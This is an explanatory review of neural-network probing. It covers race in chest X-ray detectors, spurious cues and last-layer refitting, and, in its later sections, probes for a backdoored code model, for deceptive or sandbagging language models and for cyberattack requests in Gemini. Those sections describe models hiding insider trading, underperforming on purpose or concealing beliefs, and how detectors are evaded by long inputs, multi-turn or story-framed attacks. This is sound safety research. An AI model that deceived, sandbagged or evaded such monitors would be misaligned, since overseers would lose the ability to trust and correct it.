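Suppose an X-ray detector's last layer has two activations, x₁ and x₂, and its disease score is x₁ + x₂. In scenario B, one group of patients might have activations (2, 1) and another (1, 2). A probe with weights (1, −1) separates the groups perfectly, but both have a disease score of 3. In scenario C, the groups might have activations (2, 2) and (1, 1). A probe again separates them perfectly, but their disease scores are now 4 and 2. The probe's AUC is 1 in both scenarios because it learns its own weights and does not use those of the output layer. A low AUC would point to scenario A, but even a perfect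 AUC does not distinguish B from C. If race should play no part in the diagnosis, a detector in scenario C is not safe to use, while one in scenario B may be.

### Resampling, joint training and inspection

Glocker and colleagues therefore added three tests that don't depend on the probe alone. They focused on two of the detector's outputs, "no finding" (a clear X-ray) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs).

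Glocker and colleagues first tested whether the detector treats the groups differently. They set one threshold for all patients so that 20% of those without a given label would wrongly receive it. For "no finding", such an error means that the detector labels a sick patient as healthy. This error was more common for Black patients, but the groups in the test set also differed in age and in the share of patients who were ill. To correct for this, the researchers resampled the test set with replacement until the groups matched in size, age and rate of disease.

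| CheXpert | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly labelled "no finding", original test set | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| Wrongly labelled "no finding", balanced test set | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Effusions detected, original test set | 77% | 78% | 71% |
| Effusions detected, balanced test set | 78% | 80% | 72% |

Balancing removed the difference for "no finding" but not the one for effusion. On the Boston X-rays, the rate of wrong "no finding" labels for Black patients fell from 25% to 21%. A further check supports the view that the make-up of the test set caused most of this difference. When each collection was tested with a detector trained on the other, the rates for Black patients were again 23% and 25%, although the two training sets had quite different mixes of patients.

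The remaining difference for effusion is harder to interpret. On CheXpert the detector is worse for Black patients, with an AUC of 0.85 on the balanced test set, compared with 0.87 for White patients and 0.88 for Asian patients. On the Boston X-rays it also detects fewer of Black patients' effusions (80%, compared with 85% for White patients), but it raises fewer false alarms for them, and its AUC is slightly higher for them than for the other groups. A different threshold would probably remove most of the detection gap on the Boston X-rays.

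In the second test, a single network learned to predict disease, sex and race together, with a separate output layer for each. If race were informative about disease, including it in training should change how well the network detects disease. Performance hardly changed, with an AUC on CheXpert of 0.86 for both labels, compared with 0.87 for the ordinary detector. This could also happen if the ordinary detector already encoded race, but Glocker and colleagues argue that race would then be about as readable from that detector as from the joint network. The AUC for race was instead about 0.17 lower for the ordinary detector. It is therefore unlikely that the detector represents race strongly, though a weak trace could still influence its output.

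For the third test, they looked at the directions in which the last layer's activations vary most. In the ordinary detector, the first direction separated sick patients from healthy ones, and plots showed no obvious pattern by race or sex. In the joint network, the first direction mainly reflected sex, the second disease, and the third and fourth race, so disease and race lay along different directions, as in scenario B.

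Statistical tests were less reassuring than the plots. On the balanced test set, the ordinary detector's scores for effusion were distributed differently for Black patients than for White or Asian patients, and its scores for "no finding" differed for Asian patients. Glocker and colleagues report no strong evidence that the detector uses race. That is fair, but there is no strong evidence that it ignores race either. Race might shift the score for effusion, or doctors might have missed more effusions in Black patients, which would make the labels wrong in a way that resampling can't correct.

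The pattern also varies between networks. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023) compared the CheXpert detector with a large pretrained network for chest X-rays. Male and female patients differed clearly along all four main directions of the pretrained network's features, and the racial groups were further apart than in the detector.

### Is a positive probe necessary for use?

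Glocker and colleagues say that a positive probe result is necessary but not sufficient to show that a network uses a property. They compare the probe to a medical test that never misses a case but may give any number of false positives. Their claim that a positive result is not sufficient is well supported, but their claim that it is necessary is too strong, for two reasons.

One is that a network can use a property in an early layer and then discard it. Imagine that X-rays of one group come out brighter by exactly one unit for reasons unrelated to disease, and that an early layer recognises the group and subtracts that unit. The last layer then contains only the corrected brightness, and a probe there does no better than guessing. Yet changing the early layer's record of the group would change the diagnosis. (This particular use of race would make the detector fairer, and Glocker and colleagues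 mention research in which fairness requires such information.)

A linear probe can also miss differences that affect the diagnosis, even when it reads the last layer. Suppose the disease score is 2 for sick patients and −2 for healthy ones in one group, and 1 and −1 in the other, with half of each group sick. The two groups have the same average score, and a linear probe that reads this score has an AUC of 0.5 for group membership. But a detector with its threshold at 1.5 would find every sick patient in the first group and none in the second. Similarly, the Othello model relied on stone colours that linear probes read poorly.

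The claim holds if the probe is flexible enough and reads the layer where the network uses the property. Even then, it has little practical value for race in X-rays. Every network passed the test, including the one with random weights, so an auditor learns nothing about a detector from a pass.

### Audits since 2025

Later audits have mostly repeated the probe on pretrained networks. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) fitted a linear probe to one such network on 480 chest X-rays, balanced by sex, age and race, and asked three radiologists with more than ten years of experience to guess the same attributes. The probe predicted them more accurately than the radiologists did, which supports the concern that doctors can't catch such a fault by eye. This doesn't show that the network learned race from X-rays, because a probe on a network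 trained on photographs might also outperform the radiologists, and the probe, unlike the radiologists, had labelled examples to learn from.

The most informative recent audit removes the attribute and measures the damage. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, studied six frozen networks on 230,697 X-rays from the Boston hospital. For each of 24 patient attributes, they did the following:

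1. Fit a linear regression that predicts the activations from the attribute.
2. Subtract the predicted part. For a yes-or-no attribute, this shifts the two groups so that their average activations coincide.
3. Train a new linear classifier for each of ten findings, such as effusion or an enlarged heart, on what is left.
4. Compare its AUC with that of a classifier trained on the original activations.

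| Attribute | AUC of a probe for the attribute | Average loss in AUC for the findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The attribute that was easiest to read mattered least. Heart failure was harder to read than race but mattered twelve times as much. The best predictor of the loss was how strongly an attribute correlates with a finding in the patients' records, which explained about half of the variation. This makes sense because heart failure causes fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart, so subtracting it removes signs of the findings that the classifier is meant to detect.

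For race, the results suggest something close to scenario B, with two limits. First, Kim and colleagues trained a new classifier after each removal. This tests whether a classifier needs information about race, but a hospital's existing detector might use race even if it could do without it. Second, the subtraction was linear, and a probe with a hidden layer could still predict race from the edited activations with an AUC of 0.91. But when they erased five of the attributes with a non-linear method, removing sex and race again had the smallest effects.

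Kim and colleagues also found that the AUC for a given finding differed by 0.069 on average between the best and the worst of four racial groups. Subtracting race from the activations of the six networks barely changed this gap (0.071 before, 0.070 after), and subtracting heart failure and a related heart condition widened it to 0.079. A classifier can thus perform unequally across groups for reasons other than a linear trace of race in its activations. The gap of 0.069 overstates the disparity, because the difference between the highest and lowest of four noisy numbers is never negative, so the noise does not average out. Averaged over networks and findings, the AUCs of the four groups lay between 0.752 and 0.767.

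This result conflicts with the common view that encoding causes unfairness. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) found that race, age and sex can be read from the frozen layers of detectors for X-rays, eye scans and skin photographs, and argues that such encoding leads to gaps between groups. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) offers a way to check this for a given task by measuring whether unfairness rises with the probe's score. Such a correlation is better evidence than a single high score, because in scenario B there is no reason to expect unfairness to rise with the score.

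An audit that combines many detection methods still needs good controls. *ShortKit-ML* (2026) runs 13 tests for unwanted cues on frozen X-ray representations and counts how many are positive. Three of the 13 were positive every time on artificial data that contained no such cue, so an auditor who uses all 13 can expect at least three positive results even from an unbiased network.

### Birds on the wrong background

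The tests for race above are indirect because an auditor can't X-ray the same chest with a different race. Backgrounds are easier to test, because an auditor can cut out a bird and paste it onto another background. The Waterbirds pictures that Uselis and Oh used were made this way. In the standard version, 95% of the 4,795 training pictures show water birds on water or land birds on land, and the other 240 show birds on the opposite background.

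In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained copies of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on different versions of these pictures. They tested each copy on ordinary test pictures and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table gives the accuracy for the group of pictures on which the network does worst.

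| Share of training pictures with a matching background | With backgrounds | Birds alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| No backgrounds in training | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any pictures of birds on the wrong background, and it misclassified most of the pictures in its worst group. Without the backgrounds, the same network with the same output layer was almost as accurate as one trained on birds alone, so it could recognise the birds, and its errors came from the influence of the background.

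The object in the foreground can also be a misleading cue. When Kirichenko and colleagues had the network name the background instead of the bird, the bird misled it. With bird type and background perfectly matched in training, accuracy was 36.1% for the worst group and 92.7% once they had removed the birds.

### Networks that are always wrong

A harder test uses Dominoes, pictures made of two halves. The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half shows something more difficult to recognize, which determines the correct answer. If the halves match in every training picture, the network can classify pictures by the top digit alone. It then scores 0% on test pictures with mismatched halves, where guessing would score 50%.

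Kirichenko and colleagues froze such networks and fitted a logistic regression to classify the bottom half, using pictures in which the halves were unrelated. For two of the three kinds of picture, accuracy was high even for the worst group. A control weakens the evidence that the network had learned the bottom half and ignored it. In this control, they fitted the same probe to a network that had learned only the top digits and so did not need to represent anything else.

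| Bottom half | Network's own accuracy, mismatched halves | Probe on this network | Probe on a network that learned only top digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or 9 | 0% | 99% | 92.5% |
| Coat or dress | 0% | about the same as the control | 92.1% |
| Car or truck | 0% | about the same as the control | 61.4% |

There is good evidence that the network learned something about the bottom half during training only for 7 and 9. A probe could tell coats from dresses, but features for telling 0 from 1 were enough for that. Cars and trucks were hard for a probe to tell apart using either network's features.

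The result changed when even 1% of the training pictures broke the rule. A probe could then read the bottom half with high accuracy for all three kinds, nearly as high as for a network trained on the bottom half alone, and clearly above the control. Learning the harder feature lets the network reduce its training error on the mismatched pictures. Hermann and Lampinen had found that networks can suppress a feature in favour of an easier one. Kirichenko and colleagues accept this but consider such cases less typical of practical problems.

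### Refitting the last layer

If the frozen layers contain the right feature but the output layer gives it too little weight, replacing the output layer alone can fix the error. Suppose a network's score is 3 × background + 1 × bird, where background is +1 for water and −1 for land, and bird is +1 for a water bird and −1 for a land bird. A water bird on land scores −3 + 1 = −2, so the network calls it a land bird. A new output layer with a weight of 0 for background and 1 for bird classifies every picture correctly.

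Kirichenko and colleagues call their version of this method deep feature reweighting. They take labelled pictures that the network has not trained on, reduce every group to the size of the smallest, and fit a logistic regression to the frozen activations. A penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful activations to zero. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights to form a new output layer. This layer is a linear probe for the network's own classes, and it is used as the classifier.

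They tested it on Waterbirds, on hair colour in CelebA and on two text tasks with BERT. In one text task, words such as "never" misleadingly suggest that two sentences contradict each other. In the other, mentions of groups such as women or Muslims misleadingly suggest that a comment is toxic.

| Task | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
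| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Contradiction | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The average here weights each group by its share of the training data, where the misleading cue is usually right. Giving up the cue therefore lowers the average by a few points, but it greatly improves accuracy on the worst group. Group DRO, which trains the entire network with extra weight on whichever group it currently handles worst, had been among the best methods. Its worst-group accuracy was 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, about the same as from refitting one layer.

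Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, asked whether methods such as group DRO produce better features or only a better output layer. In their Waterbirds runs, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. After they refitted the output layer of each network and kept the other layers frozen, the scores were 91.1% and 90.0%, so group DRO's advantage lay almost entirely in its output layer. The other tasks showed the same pattern, with differences of at most one or two points after refitting.

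They also ran the control that Glocker and colleagues had used for race. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, with a new output layer fitted to balanced Waterbirds pictures, scored 88.2% on the worst group. Training its other layers on Waterbirds beforehand raised this to 92.9%. A larger network, pretrained on a version of ImageNet that has many of these birds as classes, scored 94% without that extra training and 94.3% with it. Most of the bird information the probe uses was therefore in the network before it was trained on the misleading backgrounds, so Waterbirds is poor evidence that networks learn the right feature despite a misleading cue. The Dominoes networks started from random weights, so their results at a 99% match are more convincing.

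### When refitting fails

The first condition for failure, which follows from Dominoes, is that the cue matches the label in every training picture and is far simpler than the proper feature. The frozen layers may then hold too little of that feature for a new output layer to use.

Uselis and Oh found on CelebA that a new last layer fitted to unbalanced pictures still does badly on the worst group. Refitting therefore requires someone to know what the misleading cue is, or at least to collect pictures in which it no longer holds.

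Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, add a less obvious condition, which concerns noise. In their model, the label y equals the proper feature c plus some noise, and the misleading cue s equals y plus other noise. If the two noises have variances η_c² and η_s², the best prediction in training is

α c + (1 − α) s, where α = η_s² / (η_c² + η_s²)

The network thus relies mainly on whichever feature has less noise. In Waterbirds this is the bird, which always matches the label, while the background mismatches in 5% of the pictures. If the proper feature c is instead the noisier one, with a noise variance of 4 against 1 for s, then α is 0.2, and a network with room for one learned feature will learn 0.2c + 0.8s. On new data, where s is only noise, the refit must multiply this feature by five to recover c, which gives c + 4s. With the variances swapped, α is 0.8, and multiplying by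 1.25 gives c + 0.25s, which is much closer to c.

Ye and colleagues proved bounds on the error after refitting for two-layer linear networks, then tested the idea on Dominoes with a pretrained network. When the proper feature was noisier than the cue, refitting after training gave lower accuracy than refitting on the original pretrained layers. Their remedy is to learn some features without labels, freeze them, and train only the rest with labels. It beat ordinary training and several specialised methods, by up to 4.5 points when the noise was large. This difference in noise matters in medicine, where the recorded diagnosis is often uncertain, unlike cues such as the type of scanner.

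Izmailov and colleagues trained networks to detect a collapsed lung in a collection of chest X-rays where most of the positive cases already have a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment. A network that detects the tube instead will miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. Here too, refitting the output layer rarely improved results for the worse-performing group, which the researchers take as a sign that the layer already weighted its features well. The result could equally mean that the frozen layers contain little about the collapsed lung itself. Comparing it with a network trained directly on balanced X-rays would help separate the two explanations.

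Replacing a network's output layer changes its behavior less than retraining the whole network. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the output layer of an ImageNet network on repainted pictures, the share of its answers that followed shape instead of texture rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. A network trained entirely on such pictures reached 81.4%.

### The same probe with opposite aims

The race probe tests for information that the detector perhaps should not use, while the bird probe tests for information that the network should use more. In both cases, a network trained on everyday photographs scored nearly as high as the network under study. This matters far more for race, because the "reading race" study drew a conclusion about what the detector had learned, and the control removes the support for that conclusion. Someone who refits an output layer wants a classifier that works on new pictures,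 so the source of its features makes little difference.

How easily a probe can read a feature and how much the network uses it can even change in opposite directions. In many of the networks that Izmailov and colleagues trained on CelebA, gender became harder to read during training, although networks trained on these pictures typically misclassify blond men. An auditor who tracked only the probe's score for gender would have taken its fall as an improvement.

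Either kind of audit should therefore start by measuring the error rate for each group, on a test set in which the groups are otherwise comparable. If there is a gap, refitting the last layer on balanced data helps to find its cause. A large improvement means that the proper feature was readable but the old output layer weighted it badly, as with the birds. If the gap remains, the cause may be the frozen layers, the labels or real differences between the groups' images, and a probe for race cannot distinguish between these.

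## Probes as detectors, and how they fare on new data

Researchers mostly used the probes described so far to learn about a network. A probe used as a detector only has to flag certain inputs reliably, such as a picture the network is about to misclassify or a request for help with a cyberattack. The network need not use the information the probe reads. The detector's value depends on how well it works on the inputs it will receive in practice, which are rarely quite like its training data, and on whether a detector that needs fewer resources would do as well.

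### Predicting a classifier's mistakes

In *Probing Network Decisions*, Joung, Lee and Choi (2025) trained probes to predict whether an image classifier's answer is right. They ran labelled images through a frozen classifier and marked each answer as a "hit" or a "miss". The probe, a small network with three fully connected layers, learned to predict hits and misses from the activations just before the classifier's output layer. Because misses are rare, they gave them double weight in the probe's loss.

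| Pictures | Classifier's accuracy | Probe's accuracy | Probe's AUC | Misses let through if 95% of hits pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 98.5% | 98.6% | 0.98 | 4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 92.9% | 92.3% | 0.86 | 45% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.6% | 84.1% | 0.84 | 69% |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | 83.9% | 84.6% | 0.84 | 60% |

A detector that labels every answer a hit is right as often as the classifier is, so the classifier's accuracy is the baseline for the probe's. The probe is clearly more accurate than this baseline only on CIFAR-10, and it is less accurate on Fashion-MNIST. The AUCs show that the probe ranks misses below hits much better than chance. But outside MNIST, a threshold that accepts 95% of the hits also accepts roughly half or more of the misses.

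The probability the classifier gives to its chosen class already serves as a warning of possible errors. Joung and colleagues found that this probability was higher for pictures that the probe marked as hits, and they conclude that the probe reads the classifier's uncertainty. They did not compare the probe's AUC with that of the probability itself. That comparison is essential because the activations the probe reads fully determine the classifier's probabilities, and the probe might get its whole score by recomputing them. There is no good evidence yet that the probe adds anything to the classifier's confidence. Hewitt and colleagues' conditional probing, with the probabilities as the baseline, would show whether it does.

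### A planted backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular cue triggers. Anthropic had trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. In a 2024 post, Anthropic tested whether a probe could tell from the prompt alone that the model was about to insert a flaw. The method needs only two short texts:

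1. Write a question asking the model whether it is a helpful AI, once with the answer "no" and once with the answer "yes".
2. Run both texts through the backdoored model, and store a middle layer's activations at the last word fragment.
3. Subtract the activations for "yes" from those for "no". The difference is the probe's direction.
4. Run new prompts through the model and score each by how far its activations lie along this direction.

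The AUC was 0.993, although neither text mentions code, security or the year. The probe did not fire on questions unrelated to coding in either year, so it wasn't simply responding to the date. The same method found no separation in a model without the backdoor.

The choice of direction mattered surprisingly little. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUC of 0.953. When a layer has thousands of activations, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular direction, so it can pick up a difference only if that difference is very large compared with the other variation. Here it was that large, since in some middle layers the activations for coding questions varied most along a direction that marked the presence of the trigger. Anthropic warns that the training that planted the backdoor may have caused this. A model that had learned to deceive in some other way might not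 represent its intentions so prominently, and the AUC of 0.99 would then be little evidence of how easy that model is to catch.

Fine-tuning can also leave traces unrelated to the behaviour of interest. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned one copy of each of five language models on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones. Linear probes could tell the two copies' activations apart almost perfectly. But a control showed that fine-tuning leaves a strong trace whatever the training data contains, with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer on. Zolfaghari argues that this trace is largely separate from the signal for wrong answers. The AUC for the wrong-answer signal fell to near chance on reworded versions of the same questions.

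The fingerprint can't explain the backdoor result, because a single model read all the prompts in that test. It is a serious problem when honest and dishonest examples come from different models. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested a detector for sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. It used a numerical representation of the model's text instead of the model's activations. The detector caught 89% of cases when the data mixed several models, but only 2% when the honest and dishonest texts came from the same model, because it had learned to recognize which model was writing.

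### Strategic deception

A lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, and we can't directly check what a language model believes. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) describes how Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, approached this problem in 2025. They gave Llama 3.3 70B pairs of texts containing the same statement of fact, which followed an instruction to be honest in one text and an instruction to be deceptive in the other. The probe receives only the activations for the statement, so it can't get the label directly from the wording of the instruction. It can still get the label indirectly, because a language model mixes information from earlier words into its activations for later ones.

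Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested their probes on quite different situations, in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety test. Logistic regression was the best method for telling deceptive replies from unrelated conversations, but the methods performed about equally well at telling deceptive replies from honest ones. The comparison with honest replies is more informative, because unrelated conversations also differ from the deceptive replies in topic and tone.

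Cooney, Africa and Irving retested this probe in *Did you lie?* (2026). They point out that many earlier test models had learned to make false statements, but there was no good evidence that the models believed the opposite, so results on them are hard to interpret. They therefore trained 13 models that state the hidden belief in their chain of thought and then deny it in their answer. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lies and on truthful answers, so guessing scores 0.5.

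When a prompt told ordinary models to lie, the detectors had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85, and they did better on more capable models. On the 13 models trained to lie, the Apollo probe scored 0.52. A new probe, which reads the activations after a follow-up question about lying, scored 0.65. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had used the same chains of thought to verify the hidden beliefs.

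Some of the 13 models had been trained to keep the user's gender secret, and Cooney and colleagues also prompted ordinary models to do the same. The Apollo probe failed in both cases, so it seems to miss this kind of lie whether it comes from training or a prompt. The new probe worked well on the prompted models and failed only on the trained ones. Since fine-tuning made deception harder for one probe to detect but had made the backdoor easy to find, a high score on one artificially trained model is poor evidence of how a probe will do on another.

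### New types of lie

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on outright fabrications and truthful replies, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. The table shows the AUC of a logistic regression probe at two depths in a 24-billion-parameter language model. The last column gives the AUC of a probe trained on half of the test data.

| Lie in the test | 20% depth | 66% depth | Probe trained on this kind of lie |
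|---|---|---|---|
| A false claim about itself, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| A wrong answer to a multiple-choice question about a dangerous subject | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The last column shows that all four kinds of lie can be detected from activations somewhere in the model. It isn't a strict upper bound for the other columns, because its probe used activations taken after a follow-up question about whether the reply was deceptive.

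In the last row, the AUC of 0.13 means that the probe ranked the honest reply as more deceptive than the lie in 87% of pairs. Reversing its output would give a good detector, but only someone who already had labelled examples of this lie would know to do so. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents this lie in the opposite way to a fabrication. A simpler explanation may be that the probe responds to something other than deception, such as dubious content. A false denial of dangerous knowledge reads like a cautious refusal, while in the honest reply the model admits to knowing something dangerous, so such a probe would rank the two in the wrong order.

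They also trained probes separately on fabrications, exaggerations and omissions. The best type of training data varied from test to test, and a mixture of all three was never the best. Neither depth was best on every test. Similarly, the best layer of an image classifier depends on how the new pictures differ from the old ones.

The small size of these probes is probably not the main reason for their failures. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to answer whether they had just lied. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on types of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types. Detectors worked on a new type mainly when it looked similar on the surface to one they were trained on. For example, training on one kind of feigned inability helped with another, deliberately playing bad chess moves,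 but training on factual lies did not help with role play.

The labels may explain some of the failures. About a quarter of Hopkins and colleagues' labels changed when a stronger model reviewed them. A model playing a company's spokesperson may also represent its role rather than an intention to deceive, in which case a probe for lying would have nothing to detect.

### Directions that transfer

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) asked whether a probe fails on new data because the information is missing or because the probe reads the wrong directions. They trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B's lies in role play and tested them on three other datasets. They also tried restricting the probe to some of the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations, which are the directions in which those activations vary most.

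| Probe | Concealing insider trading in a report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role play, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role play, components chosen by their described meaning | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role play, components chosen with labelled test-type data | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on test-type data, all 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

On the third set, also about insider trading, the ordinary probe already had an AUC of 0.874, which left little to improve.

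For the third row, Yoo and Skapars added components one at a time, always choosing the one that most improved the AUC on examples of the new kind, but still trained the probe's weights on role play alone. With about 8 to 15 components, the probe nearly matched one trained on the new kind of lie. Role-play data can therefore train a probe to detect the new lies, given the right components. But the components with the largest weights in the ordinary probe transferred no better than the full set of activations.

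Choosing components this way requires labelled examples of the new lie, which someone building a detector may not have. The second row shows a method that doesn't need them. For each component, a language model compared the 16 role-play examples with the highest and lowest values, described what distinguished them, and rated how likely the distinction was to apply elsewhere. Keeping the 19 components with the best ratings closed 78% of the gap to the third row for insider trading, but only 25% for sandbagging. This is promising, but it has so far been tried with only one model and one training set.

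### Harmful requests

Probes for harmful requests provide the clearest evidence of what a failing detector has learned. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier on last-layer activations from one collection of harmful requests and one of harmless requests. For the language model Gemma 3 4B, the classifier was 99.6% accurate on held-out requests from the same two collections, but only 29.5% accurate on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests it had never seen.

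HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so 29.5% is the share the probe caught and should not be compared with a 50% baseline. A badly placed threshold is probably not the whole explanation for the low share, although it could make a probe miss most harmful requests even if the probe ranks them above harmless ones. Wang and colleagues also tested the probes on Dolly, a collection of harmless instructions. When the harmful training examples came from the ForbiddenQuestions collection, the probes for six of the seven models flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench. For Gemma 3 27B, the probe flagged 10% of the harmless instructions and none of the harmful requests.

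Classifiers that only count words and short phrases did about as well as the probes on the original data, mostly scoring above 95%, so a high score there doesn't show that a probe detects harm. To find out what the probes relied on, Wang and colleagues had a language model replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. They then had it reword these harmless requests. The table gives the probes' accuracy; the correct answer for both altered versions is "harmless".

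| Language model | Original data, with AdvBench as the harmful collection | Harmless content, same phrasing | Harmless content, new phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes classified about three quarters of the harmless requests as harmful when they were phrased like the harmful ones, but few of them once the phrasing changed. Single words also misled the probes, which flagged 40 to 80% of harmless questions containing alarming vocabulary, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a process on a computer.

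### How a probe comes to rely on wording

Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. The second is 3 for questions and −3 for instructions. If all the harmful training examples are questions and all the harmless ones are instructions, the average activations are (1, 3) for harmful examples and (−1, −3) for harmless ones. A difference-of-means probe then has weights (2, 6). It separates the training examples perfectly, with scores of 20 and −20, but most of each score comes from whether the request is a question or an instruction.

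| New data | Scores of harmful requests | Scores of harmless requests | AUC | Harmful requests caught with a threshold of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything is an instruction | −16 | −20 | 1 | 0% |
| Half of each group are questions | 20 or −16 | 16 or −20 | 0.75 | 50% |
| Harmful instructions, harmless questions | −16 | 16 | 0 | 0% |

The same probe can look perfect, mediocre or worse than guessing, depending on how form and harm are related in the new data. More training examples of the same kind would not help, because form would predict harm in those too. The training data must instead include harmful and harmless examples of both forms, so that form no longer predicts harm. If half of each training group are questions, the averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the weights become (2, 0), and the probe works in every row of the table.

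A test on new topics doesn't reveal such a clue if the format stays the same. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on a small language model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from truthful answers about science and history. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template that all the lies shared. Truth probes that worked on new topics but failed on negated statements had a similar weakness. Shared clues may also explain why mixing three types of lie didn't help Moustafa and colleagues, since all three came from the same collection and could have clues in common that the tests lacked.

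### Probes in Gemini

Google uses probes in Gemini, its main language model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the research in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their training data includes ordinary requests, attacks, and harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as how a well-known breach happened. It also includes multi-turn conversations, only some of which become malicious. This variety makes alarming vocabulary a less reliable sign of an attack. In the test, the probe they selected flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions, compared with 14.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model given a detection prompt.

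Long inputs caused the most dramatic failure. The standard linear probe scores each word fragment and averages the scores:

s = (1/n) Σ_j w · x_j

Here x_j holds the activations for fragment j, and n is the number of fragments. Suppose a harmful request has 50 fragments that each score 10, and a user attaches code with 899,950 fragments that each score −0.1. The average is still about −0.1, because the request barely changes it. In the test, where long inputs averaged about 900,000 fragments, this probe missed 99% of the attacks.

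Taking the highest single score instead tends to cause false alarms, because among 900,000 fragments a few are likely to score high by chance. One such probe caught every long attack but flagged 44% of harmless long inputs. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues built a probe that computes a weighted average within each window of ten fragments, using learned weights, and takes the highest of these averages.

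| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all fragments | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe, trained on short inputs | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Selected probe with windows, trained on short inputs | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with a prompt | 55.4% | 0.2% | 3.71% |
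| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The overall error is an average over nine tests that weights false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each fragment. Training it on long inputs fixed the problem but made training 22 times as expensive. The windows worked nearly as well without any long training examples, because Kramár and colleagues knew which shift to expect and could design for it.

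They write that their probes outperform language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The cost is so low because Gemini has to compute the activations anyway. "Outperform" is too strong, since the selected probe has a lower error than Flash-Lite but a somewhat higher error than Flash. The uncertainties are wide, so "comparable" is fairer.

False alarms matter so much because attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a million requests would include 100 attacks. The selected probe would catch about 91 of them, since it misses 8.6% of short attacks. It would also flag 0.7% of ordinary requests, or about 7,000, so only one alarm in 78 would be real. AUC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

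A second check can remove many of these false alarms. In Google's version, a request with a very low probe score passes, one with a very high score counts as an attack, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judges the rest. Sending Flash 8% of the requests gave a lower estimated error than either detector alone. Kramár and colleagues estimate that such a combination can outperform Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

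Varied training data and a better design did not overcome every distribution shift. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, although its training data included such conversations, and 42% of a set of attacks rewritten as stories. Flash missed 14% and 21% of these attacks, respectively.
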